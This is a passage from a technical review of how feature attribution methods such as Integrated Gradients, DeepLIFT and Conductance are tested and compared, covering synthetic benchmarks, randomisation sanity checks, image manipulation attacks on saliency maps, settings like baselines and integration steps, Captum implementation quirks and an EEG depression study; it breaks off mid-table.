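Rao and colleagues solved this by changing the network. In their DiFull test, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier, so the other photographs can't affect its logit. Any credit given to them is therefore wrong. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input scored almost perfectly. Grad-CAM did worse, because averaging the gradients gave credit to a second photograph of the same class that had no influence on the output.

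Integrated Gradients can fail this test only through side effects such as enlarging the maps, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero. DeepLIFT's multipliers would also be zero if the connections are really absent. But DeepLIFT could give the other photographs credit if they were connected through two branches that always cancel, as in the earlier network f − g. Rao and colleagues make the same point about layer-wise relevance propagation.

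Böhle and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 3 × 3 grids of photographs, where a method that spread its scores evenly would get 0.11. They used the CoDA Net, an unusual architecture that multiplies each input by weights it calculates from that input. These products form the network's own map of contributions, which identified the correct photograph better than any other method they tested on it, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

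This comparison is hard to apply to ordinary convolutional networks. Without biases, the units of the CoDA Net used on CIFAR-10 double their output when their input doubles. With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients must then equal gradient times input, and so must any version of DeepLIFT that uses the gradient for products. Agreement between the methods on such a network would again result from the network's design.

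### Shapes, tetrominoes and synthetic birds

Some benchmarks use drawn images whose labels follow a known rule. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) uses 65 × 65 pixel images of circular and square frames. The network had to decide which type of frame covered more area. Relative to a blank image, pixels in circles should count for the class "circles" and pixels in squares against it, so the test checks the signs of the scores as well as their positions.

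The network had three convolutional layers, each followed by max pooling, and three fully connected layers. It learned from 450,000 images and classified just over 99% of the test images correctly. The training set was deliberately large because the planted answer is a fair standard only if the network has learned the rule almost perfectly.

High accuracy doesn't prove the network learned this exact rule. A network could recognise squares by their corners and estimate their size from the distance between the corners. An accurate attribution would then concentrate on the corners, and the benchmark would count the low scores elsewhere as errors. Mamalakis and colleagues accept that some mismatch will always remain because the network only approximates the rule.

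One problem they report is that some methods ignore inputs with a value of zero. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT do this when the baseline is blank, because they multiply by the difference between the input and the baseline. Every background pixel therefore scores zero under both methods, which makes their maps look more alike. Suppose a tenth of the pixels belong to circles and the rest are background, and that the two methods' scores on the circles are unrelated, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation over the whole image is still 0.47. Researchers should leave out pixels that equal the baseline when they measure agreement between these methods.

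In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) placed T-shaped and L-shaped tetrominoes on noisy 64 × 64 pixel backgrounds. In the simplest task, the label depends on which shape is present. In the task whose label is hardest to infer from single pixels, both shapes are always present and each can be lighter or darker than the background. The label depends on whether the two match in brightness, so neither shape is informative alone. Clark et al. trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network with four convolutional layers, and applied sixteen attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients.

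They also scored images with simple edge-detection filters and with random numbers, neither of which uses the network. Popular attribution methods often failed to do significantly better than these. Explanations of different architectures trained on the same task could also differ greatly.

Part of the problem may be that a network doesn't need every pixel of a shape. Clark and colleagues discuss this objection and include a measure that allows for it, the share of total importance that falls on the planted pixels. If a network used only one of a tetromino's four blocks, a perfect explanation could score 100% on this measure but as little as 25% on another of their measures, the share of top-ranked pixels that lie in the shape.

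The benchmark also defines importance by the data, not by the network. In some of its backgrounds, neighbouring pixels have similar noise, so a pixel beside the shape can be a suppressor variable, which helps the model only by cancelling noise. Clark and colleagues count credit for such a pixel as a false positive. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT must give identical scores on their linear model, so both would credit the same suppressors.

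Testing whole parts avoids some of the difficulties of testing single pixels. *FunnyBirds* (2023) introduces 50,500 images of 50 synthetic bird species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. The exact position of every part is known, and researchers can remove a part without turning the bird into another species. They can then compare the effect on the network's output with the sum of an attribution method's scores over the part's pixels. With only five parts, however, two unrelated rankings would put the same part first in one image out of five on average, whereas unrelated pixel rankings would almost never share their top pixel.

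## Tests on randomised networks and manipulated images

Two methods' maps can agree because both methods use the same image and the same network architecture. Researchers can test for this by replacing the trained weights with random numbers. If the maps agree as closely on the random network as on the trained one, the agreement must come from the image, the architecture or the methods themselves, rather than from what the network has learned.

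Researchers have mainly used random weights to test one method at a time. They compare the method's map for the trained network with its map for the randomised one. If the map barely changes, it can't explain anything the network learned.

### The factor that both methods share

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both multiply by the difference between a pixel and its baseline, so their scores have the form

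aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · kᵢ,

where kᵢ is the average gradient or the multiplier. Only kᵢ depends on the network. In the following example, the two methods' values of k are unrelated. Their Pearson correlation is 0, and so is that of their absolute values.

| Pixel | Input minus baseline | Average gradient | DeepLIFT multiplier | Integrated Gradients score | DeepLIFT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
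| 2 | 10 | 1 | −4 | 10 | −40 |
| 3 | 10 | −1 | −1 | −10 | −10 |
| 4 | 10 | −3 | 2 | −30 | 20 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | −4 | 1 | −4 |
| 7 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | −3 | 2 | −3 | 2 |

The signed scores also have a Pearson correlation of 0, but their absolute values have a correlation of 0.64. The Spearman correlation is 0.05 for the signed scores and 0.78 for the absolute values. Both methods give the first four pixels large scores, positive or negative, because those pixels differ most from the baseline.

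Background pixels that equal the baseline strengthen the effect, as in the images of circles and squares. Suppose they make up 80% of a handwritten digit's image and the values of k for the other pixels are independent random numbers. The Spearman correlation of the absolute scores is then about 0.98. The correlation of the signed scores is 0 if k is positive as often as negative, but the signed scores are correlated too if k is mostly positive for both methods.

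### Replacing the trained weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomised Inception v3 in 17 stages, from the output back to the first layers. They did the same with a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

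They compared each method's new map with its original one in four ways:

- Spearman correlation of the absolute scores
- Spearman correlation of the signed scores
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches
- the correlation between the maps' histograms of gradients, which record the directions of edges.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU, hardly changed.

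The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. On a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. The Spearman correlation of the absolute scores also indicated that the maps were similar, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The common factor explains both results, because the outline comes from the image while the random weights randomise the signs.

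SSIM and the histograms also indicated similarity, even though Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs for these measures. SSIM's result may be partly due to the small constants in its formula. When both patches are almost zero, these constants dominate and the index is close to 1. Keeping the signs therefore does not always prevent a high similarity score.

On Inception v3, the signed correlations for the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients followed the same curve. Each curve compares a method only with itself, so this doesn't mean that the three maps were alike. The experiments included DeepLIFT only on MNIST.

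Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Many attributions from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had different signs from those for a properly trained network, but the shape of the digit was still clear. In another experiment, they multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients. The structure of the image still dominated the result, especially when the image contained many zeros.

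The image can also affect k itself. Adebayo and colleagues consider a network with one random 3 × 3 filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum over all positions. A pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. The same ReLUs are active throughout a uniform region, so the gradient is constant there, but it changes at edges, where different ReLUs are active. The gradient map therefore resembles the output of an edge detector, even though the network is untrained.

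### Rules that ignore the later layers

Some methods fail the test because of their backpropagation rules. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) studied rules that pass back only positive contributions, including a common version of LRP. Under these rules, each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Multiplying many such matrices together pushes all starting vectors towards the same direction.

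For example, take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and let the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for two classes. The vectors start at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. After one multiplication they are (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a similarity of 0.8. After two they are (5, 4) and (4, 5), with a similarity of 0.98. Likewise, the maps for two classes in a deep network can end up nearly identical apart from their scale. If the matrix instead has rows (2, −1) and (1, 2), with one negative entry, the vectors stay at right angles however many times we multiply them.

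Sixt and colleagues tested this on a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, on VGG-16 and on ResNet-50, with 200 images each. They started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and measured how closely the vectors aligned as they passed back through the layers. For most of the modified rules, the similarity reached at least 0.99. The maps for the correct class and for a randomly chosen class were also almost identical, with an SSIM close to 1. For the methods that did not converge, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8.

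DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method that passed. Its rule for linear layers lets negative weights turn positive contributions into negative ones, and vice versa. When Sixt and colleagues altered DeepLIFT to keep positive and negative contributions separate, it converged like the other methods. They argued that Integrated Gradients avoids the problem because it uses the ordinary gradient, which doesn't converge in this way.

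This rules out the possibility that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agree because both ignore the later layers. The common factor could still explain the agreement, since it affects the maps whether or not the later layers do.

Sixt and colleagues also found that a bug in the earlier study's code for Guided Backpropagation had kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. With the bug corrected, the method was still insensitive to the later layers.

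### What a pass or a failure means

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that methods that do well on the randomisation test can do badly on others. In 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the regions each method scored highest with blurred copies and measured the fall in the class score. The score fell more for regions chosen by Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP than for those chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. On the randomisation test, Guided Backpropagation did much worse than those last three methods.

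Blurring mainly tests the importance of detail, so a method that merely detects edges could do well. Binder and colleagues also give two theoretical reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change when the network is randomised.

Noise can make a method seem more sensitive to the weights than a smooth method. A method that returned new random numbers each time would have a correlation of about zero between its maps for the trained and randomised networks, which is the best possible result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and Integrated Gradients keeps some of this noise.

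The second reason is that the randomised network still contains much of the trained one. If only the top layers are random, the lower layers still respond to the same parts of the image. An input that has no effect on the lower layers can't affect the output either, so an accurate method must give it a low score both before and after randomisation. Skip connections preserve even more. In ResNet-34, randomising a single late layer left the logits strongly correlated with their original values, so a faithful map shouldn't have changed completely.

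Strong activations also tend to remain important under random weights. Suppose that one group of units has activations at least five times as large as those of another group of the same size. If the first group makes a positive total contribution to a unit in the next layer, the chance that the second group contributes more is at most

½ − arctan(5)/π ≈ 6%.

With four times as many weak units as strong ones, the limit is still only 12%.

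Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether random weights affect a method at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. They also recommend keeping the signs of the scores, and credit this point to Sundararajan and Taly, who showed in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes when the scores are signed.

The result of a randomisation test also depends on the images used. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built tasks from images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. A useful map should highlight that object, and a map for a random network should look different. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. A method's failure on ordinary photographs can therefore result partly from the task, because the map can't change much when a photograph has one central object.

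*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the randomisation test to a vision transformer and reports absolute rank and Pearson correlations, of which Pearson shows more similarity. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that maps from modified backpropagation represent the input information that the network uses, instead of scoring each input. On this view, a map that changes little when the network is randomised may still be useful, but it doesn't assign each input a share of the output.

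### Random weights as a control for agreement

Adebayo, Sixt, Binder and their colleagues compare a method's maps before and after randomisation. They don't compare Integrated Gradients with DeepLIFT on the same random network, which is the control we would need, and they don't test Conductance.

The control is easy to run but can mislead. Programmers usually set the biases of a new network to zero, and new batch normalisation layers add no constant. With an all-zero baseline, the earlier proof for ReLU networks without biases then applies, so Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule must give identical scores on the random network. They would probably agree less well on the trained network, simply because training had added biases.

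A better control would be to shuffle the trained weights and biases within each layer, which destroys what the network has learned but keeps the same parameter values. Researchers could then compare the two methods' maps on the trained and shuffled networks, using signed scores and leaving out pixels that equal the baseline. If the maps agreed much more closely on the trained network, training would have contributed to the agreement, though both methods could still be wrong about how the network works.

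For hidden units, the change in activation from the baseline plays the same role as input minus baseline. Layer Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT multiply by this change directly, and Conductance includes it step by step along the path. If a researcher randomises only the layers above, the activations do not change, so the units that changed most from the baseline would tend to keep large absolute scores under all three methods. To test whether agreement on hidden units depends on training, the researcher would have to randomise the layers below as well.

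### Small changes to the image

Other tests change the image instead of the network. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for invisibly small changes to an image that alter its map but not the predicted class. They attacked the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule on 512 ImageNet photographs that the SqueezeNet network had classified correctly. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both used an image of average colour as the baseline, and Integrated Gradients used 100 steps.

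The attack takes 300 small steps:

1. Choose a measure of how far the map has moved from the original one.
2. Calculate how this measure would respond to a change in each pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value slightly in the direction that increases the measure, but never further from the original than a fixed limit.
4. Repeat, then keep the image with the largest change in its map among those with the same predicted class.

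Step 2 uses curvature, which a ReLU lacks, so Ghorbani and colleagues replaced each ReLU with the smooth softplus function during the search. They then tested the resulting images on the original network.

One version of the attack lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrated the scores in a chosen region. In a photograph of a truck, the third version shifted all three methods' maps to a cloud above the truck without changing any pixel value by more than 8.

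Even random noise had a large effect on which pixels scored highest. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 224 × 224 image would share about 2%, so the maps were still clearly related, and their overall shape changed little. The deliberate attacks changed the maps much more, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack.

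If a method keeps less than 30% of its top pixels when invisible noise is added to an image, then a 30% overlap between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT is not good evidence that the two methods disagree about the network. A single method's results can vary at least that much.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to curvature. When an image changes by a small amount δ, its gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient never changes. They describe g(w · x), a single weighted sum followed by a nonlinearity, as the simplest model open to attack. However, its gradient is g′(w · x) times w, so a change in the image scales every entry by the same factor and would leave the normalised gradient map used in their experiments unchanged. An attack on that map needs a network in which the gradients for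 different inputs depend on different nonlinearities.

They also point out that a method can be right about both images. If a tiny change to the image makes the network respond differently, an accurate map should change too. Sarpong and Commey trace manipulation and failed randomisation tests to choices within the methods that users rarely see. Both explanations can be true, because the same change can affect two methods very differently.

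### Whether both maps move together

Ghorbani and colleagues designed a separate attack for each method, so their results don't show whether an image that fools Integrated Gradients also fools DeepLIFT. In small networks, such an image can fool both methods or only Integrated Gradients.

When a function returns the minimum of two nearly equal numbers, the same tiny change to them makes both Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule switch all the credit from one number to the other.

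The network g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) gives the opposite result. Its second input rises by only 0.02 in this table, and the baseline is again zero.

| Input | Output | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT, Rescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1.99) | 0.01 | 0.03, −0.02 | 2, −1.99 |
| (3, 2.01) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The output and the Integrated Gradients scores hardly change, but the Rescale scores fall to zero. The argument of the outer ReLU is zero at the baseline. If it is slightly above zero at the input, the ReLU's multiplier is 1, and if it is slightly below, the multiplier is 0. Integrated Gradients is barely affected because it averages gradients over the path, and at (3, 1.99) the outer ReLU is active for only the last 1% of the path.

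To test this in a trained network, researchers could alter an image invisibly to attack one method, then calculate both methods' maps before and after the change. The common factor, which is the difference between the image and a black baseline, would be less of a problem here than in an ordinary comparison. An invisible change barely alters it, so most of the change in either map must come from k. The factor still makes the changes larger for bright pixels, so researchers should compare the signed changes. If these matched closely, the two methods would probably be responding to the same change in the network's behaviour.

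## Settings that create or hide agreement

Every method has settings that the user or the software must choose, and changing them can produce a very different map of the same photograph. Unless a comparison between methods holds these settings fixed, their effects can look like differences between the methods.

### The baseline

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give black pixels no credit, because both methods multiply by the difference between the input and the baseline, xᵢ − xᵢ′, which is zero for those pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows an Integrated Gradients map for the network Inception V4 in which the black parts of a killer whale don't stand out. With a baseline of another colour, pixels of that colour get no credit instead.

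They compare several alternatives, each with its own drawback.

| Baseline | Drawback |
|---|---|
| The valid image farthest from the actual one | Contains a lot of information about the image |
| A blurred copy | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Random noise | Some pixels match the image by chance |
| Many training images, with the scores averaged | Needs more samples before the scores add up correctly |

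*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) adds that averaging over training images often gives too much importance to irrelevant background.

Sturmfels and colleagues tested the baselines by removing the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 photographs. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the researchers removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the test favours baselines that resemble the removal method.

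Choosing the baseline whose map looks best can be misleading. In one experiment, MNIST digits were altered so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the label. An Integrated Gradients map averaged over training images showed that the network relied heavily on that corner. A simple edge detector produced a more convincing picture of the digit without using the network.

A baseline close to the image can also create agreement, because Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT must match if no ReLU turns on or off and no pooling window selects a different input between the baseline and the image. A lightly blurred copy of the image is usually closer to it than a black baseline is, so on the same network the two methods are likely to match better with the blurred copy.

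Software defaults can make the baselines differ without the user noticing. Captum, a PyTorch library of attribution methods, uses zero if the user doesn't supply a baseline, and after preprocessing, zero often represents grey instead of black. When a comparison uses random baselines, both methods need the same samples. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a guide to attribution software for DNA models, does this when it compares two versions of DeepLIFT.

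### Constant shifts of the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed how the images were encoded without changing the predictions. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second version for digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. If the images shift by m, changing a first-layer unit's bias from b to b − w·m cancels the shift:

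w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b.

The two networks have the same outputs and gradients for every digit. Gradient times input still gave different maps for the two networks because the pixel values had changed. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also gave different maps. With a black baseline, whose value shifted from 0 to −1 along with the images, Integrated Gradients gave identical maps.

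In the second encoding, zero stands for white, so the changed map is a valid attribution relative to a white image. Treating it as an answer to the original question would be a mistake.

Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the images by a pattern instead of a constant colour. A chequered pattern, and later a hand-drawn cat, appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps with both zero and black baselines. To find the shift m for the cat, they chose the map ŝ that gradient times input should produce and set m = ŝ/(∂F/∂x) − x. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible.

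Moving the baseline by the same pattern would have prevented this, because x − x′ would then be unchanged. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data to undo the shift would also protect many of the methods, but don't consider this a general solution. SmoothGrad didn't help, because it inherits the underlying method's response to the shift.

These tests used a fully connected network. An ordinary convolution can't cancel an added cat image, because it has one bias per filter and the image needs a different correction at each position. A convolutional network could still cancel it by subtracting the pattern in an extra first step, much as some networks subtract an average training image.

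The experiments didn't include DeepLIFT, but its scores contain the same factor x − x′. With an unshifted baseline, the cat would probably appear in both methods' maps, and anyone comparing the maps would count that as agreement.

### Logit or probability

Near a probability of 1, the softmax is almost flat, so gradients through it are tiny. *RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) notes that explaining the logit instead reduces this problem, although other layers can still saturate.

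Explaining a probability instead of a logit can affect Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT differently. In a network with two classes, the probability p is the sigmoid of the difference d between the logits. When Integrated Gradients explains p, it multiplies the gradient of d at each step by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the steps where p is near 0.5 dominate the map. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule multiplies every score by the same number, Δp/Δd, which leaves the pattern of the map unchanged.

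For example, let

d = 10x₁ − 10·ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) + 10·ReLU(x₂ − 0.5),

with both inputs rising from 0 to 1. In the first half of the path, x₁ raises d from 0 to 5. In the second half, x₂ raises it from 5 to 10.

| Target | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT, Rescale |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference d | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Probability p | 0.493, 0.007 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The methods agree exactly on the logit difference and disagree strongly on the probability. All four pairs of scores are complete.

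In DeepLIFT's original implementation on GitHub, the user specifies a target layer before the final activation function, so the program explains logits. Captum explains whatever the network returns, and the example network in its DeepLIFT code returns probabilities.

### The number of steps

The number of integration steps varies between sources. Lucas and colleagues mention a recommended range of 50 to 200, while Sturmfels and colleagues used 500. According to Captum's *Layer Attribution*, the default for conductance is 50.

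The position of the steps also matters. Captum offers five integration rules. The default, Gauss-Legendre quadrature, places more points near the two ends of the path and gives them smaller weights. On the earlier network g with the input (3, 1.99) and a zero baseline, the gradient is nonzero only for the last 1% of the path. Fifty steps give the following scores.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
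| Exact integral | 0.030 | −0.020 | 0.010 |
| Right-hand end of each interval | 0.060 | −0.040 | 0.020 |
| Middle of each interval | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gauss-Legendre | 0.030 | −0.020 | 0.010 |

The right-hand rule doubles every score, and the midpoint rule has no points in the active part of the path. Gauss-Legendre works well here because its points are dense near the end of the path, where the active part lies.

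The completeness error, the difference between the sum of the scores and F(x) − F(x′), reveals both failures. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest judging it relative to the size of the output. In this example the error is 0.01, which is as large as the output. Captum calls this error the convergence delta and can return it for Conductance and DeepLIFT too. DeepLIFT has no integration steps, so a large delta there usually means the software has applied an incomplete rule to some operation in the network.

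Using too few steps can also create agreement. With a single step, taken at the input x, Integrated Gradients is the gradient at x multiplied by x − x′, which is exactly gradient times input when the baseline x′ is zero.

### The path

The individual scores also depend on the path, so changing the path alone can create or remove a match with DeepLIFT. On g with the input (3, 1), the straight line gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5. Raising x₁ first and then x₂ gives 2 and −1, which match DeepLIFT's scores under the Rescale rule. Raising x₂ first gives 1 and 0.

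Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, let the network's gradients determine the path. The straight line changes all pixels at the same relative rate, whereas the guided path reveals the least important ones first. Consider the function

F = 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂,

with both inputs rising from 0 to 1:

1. At the baseline, the gradients are 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the path raises x₂ first.
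2. While x₁ is 0, the gradient for x₂ stays at 1, and x₂ receives a score of 1.
3. The path then raises x₁. With x₂ at 1, its gradient is 5, and x₁ receives a score of 5.

The straight line gives 4 and 2. Both pairs add up to 6, but the guided path assigns the whole interaction to x₁, the input with the larger gradient at the start.

In one photograph of a flower pot, the guided path produced less noise outside the pot than the straight line did. This is useful for display but only weak evidence that the attribution is more accurate, because the method is designed to move pixels while their gradients are small. This design also makes the path depend on the network, so the scores for a sum of two functions need not equal the sum of their separate scores.

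### Before or after the ReLU

For a hidden layer, the user has to decide whether to score each unit's value before the ReLU, z, or after it, y = ReLU(z). The choice doesn't affect total conductance, because the chain rule gives

∂F/∂z · dz/dα = ∂F/∂y · dy/dz · dz/dα = ∂F/∂y · dy/dα.

The Rescale rule also gives the same scores before and after the ReLU, because the multiplier before the ReLU contains an extra factor of Δy/Δz, which turns the change Δz into Δy.

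Layer Integrated Gradients is different because a straight line in z usually becomes a bent line in y. The hidden units a and b of g, at the input (3, 1), receive these scores:

| Method | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Total conductance | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Layer Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

Layer Integrated Gradients agrees with Conductance before the ReLU and with DeepLIFT after it. The match with Conductance holds at the first convolutional layer of any network, because that layer is linear and maps a straight line in the pixels to a straight line in its output. At deeper layers, Layer Integrated Gradients and Conductance may differ.

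In Captum, the attribute_to_layer_input option selects the layer's input instead of its output. The same difference arises if one researcher selects a convolution and another selects the ReLU that follows it.

The layer also needs a baseline. Lucas and colleagues note that the meaning of "absence" is less clear for a hidden feature than for an image. The baseline could be all zeros or the layer's activations on a black image, and biases can make these differ.

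### What the software calculates

The choice of DeepLIFT rule had a large effect in the MNIST ablation test, but Captum's *DeepLift* supports only the Rescale rule, according to its documentation. RevealCancel is planned for a later release. Captum's code for hidden layers has the same restriction. The original DeepLIFT program offers Rescale, RevealCancel and a mixture of the two, according to a copy of its instructions on GitLink. RevealCancel results therefore can't be reproduced with Captum's DeepLIFT.

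The name "Neuron Integrated Gradients" also causes confusion because it refers to two different methods. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje used it in 2018 for their faster calculation of total conductance. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* uses it for applying Integrated Gradients to the pixels, with one hidden unit's activation as the output to explain. The last column below gives the scores for unit a of g at (3, 1).

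| Captum function | What it scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LayerConductance | Hidden units, by total conductance | a: 1.5 |
| LayerIntegratedGradients | Hidden units, along a straight line in the layer | a: 2 |
| LayerDeepLift | Hidden units, by the Rescale rule | a: 2 |
| NeuronConductance | Inputs, by their contribution to the output through one unit | x₁: 1.5, x₂: 0 |
| NeuronIntegratedGradients | Inputs, by their contribution to one unit's activation | x₁: 2, x₂: 0 |

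If the maximum in a max pooling window is higher on the image than on the baseline, Captum assigns the change to the unit with the largest activation on the image. If it is lower, Captum assigns the change to the unit with the largest activation on the baseline. In the earlier example, where the maximum rose from 2 to 3, the second unit gets a contribution of 1 instead of 3, which satisfies completeness because it equals the change in the maximum.

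Overlapping max-pooling windows may still be a problem. Captum uses a PyTorch function that writes one value to each position, so if a unit has the largest activation in two windows, one of its shares would probably overwrite the other. The convergence delta would help detect this.

Captum's DeepLIFT also requires a separate ReLU object for each place the network applies a ReLU. Captum stores each object's input and output during the forward pass and deletes them after using them in the backward pass. If the network uses the same object twice, the values are missing the second time Captum needs them, and it stops with an error. PyTorch's standard ResNet code reuses ReLU objects, so the user has to give each ReLU its own object, which doesn't change the function the network computes.

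Programmers can also write a ReLU as a plain function call. Captum's older mechanism didn't detect such calls, so the backward pass used the ordinary gradient without any warning. On a network written entirely this way, with a zero baseline, Captum's DeepLIFT output would have matched gradient times input exactly. The current code applies the Rescale rule to these calls and has complete rules for products of two activations.

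Different versions of the same library can produce different attributions. According to a bug report on GitHub, a change between Captum 0.5.0 and 0.6.0 caused part of the DeepLIFT code to use only the first entry of a gradient.

### How display changes the comparison

Researchers usually process the scores before drawing a map. Sturmfels and colleagues sum the three colour channels, take the absolute value and cap the result at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels don't dominate the picture. Each such step can change the measured agreement if researchers compare methods after applying it.

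**Absolute values.** In the previous section, taking absolute values raised the correlation between two methods from 0 to 0.64. It can also lower the correlation. For F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with pixel values of 0, 0.5 and 1, the scores are 0, 0.5 and 1 with a black baseline, and −1, −0.5 and 0 with a white one. Taking absolute values changes the correlation between these two maps from 1 to −1.

**Colour channels.** Suppose one method gives a pixel's red, green and blue values scores of 4, −3 and 0, and another gives them −3, 4 and 0. Both totals are 1, so the summed maps match at that pixel even though the methods disagree about the colours. Taking absolute values before summing makes both totals 7 instead of 1.

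**Clipping.** In the five-input example near the start, clipping the scores at 2 lowers the Pearson correlation from 0.94 to −0.52, because the shared score of 20 no longer dominates. If two methods differed mainly in their extreme values, clipping would raise the correlation instead.

Smoothing can raise the correlation between two attribution maps. Suppose two maps share a signal that is constant within each block of 9 × 9 pixels, and each map also has noise that is independent between maps and pixels, with nine times the variance of the signal. Their correlation is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Averaging over each block divides the noise variance by 81 and raises the correlation to 1/(1 + 9/81) = 0.9. The maps agree about blocks, but this doesn't show that the methods agree about individual pixels.

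Captum also offers a different kind of smoothing called Noise Tunnel. It adds noise to the image several times and combines the resulting maps. One of its options averages the squared scores, which removes their signs.

### What a comparison must report

Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to the choices behind it, and that studies should report those choices. A comparison of Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Conductance needs to state:

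- the network, the preprocessing and whether the target is a logit, a difference between logits or a probability
- the baseline in the units the network receives, including the samples if there are several
- the path, the integration rule, the number of steps and the completeness error of each method
- the DeepLIFT rule and the treatment of max pooling and products
- for hidden units, the layer, its baseline and whether the scores apply before or after the ReLU
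- the software, its version, the functions used and any changes to the network's code
- the measure of agreement and all processing of the scores before it, including any excluded pixels
- how closely each method agrees with itself when one of these settings changes.

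## How far the methods agree in applied research

In applied research, nobody knows the correct attribution in advance. When two methods agree on the same network, researchers may treat the match as a check on their software, a reason to trust a map, or support for a claim about the world, such as which brain regions change in depression. These uses require different amounts of further evidence. The comparisons below include Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT but not Conductance.

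### Depression in brain recordings

In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained the convolutional network InceptionTime to detect depression from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their data came from 70 patients and 70 healthy people. The network received two-second segments from 19 channels, one per electrode, with 400 values per channel. They trained five versions and tested each on people it had not been trained on. On average, the versions classified 91% of the participants correctly.

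The study used five attribution methods. Integrated Gradients used 100 steps and a baseline of zero, which represents a channel's average value after normalisation. The DeepLIFT variant was DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over many baselines, here 40 random training segments. The other three methods were Grad-CAM, occlusion and permutation. Occlusion replaces short stretches of a channel with zeros, while permutation swaps a channel's signal between segments and measures the change in the predicted probability.

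For each method, the researchers averaged the absolute scores over time, segments and people to get one number per channel. They then compared the channel rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of channel pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nineteen channels form 171 pairs, so we can convert each tau into an approximate number of reversed pairs. Two unrelated rankings would reverse about 85 pairs on average.

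| Methods compared | Kendall's tau | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
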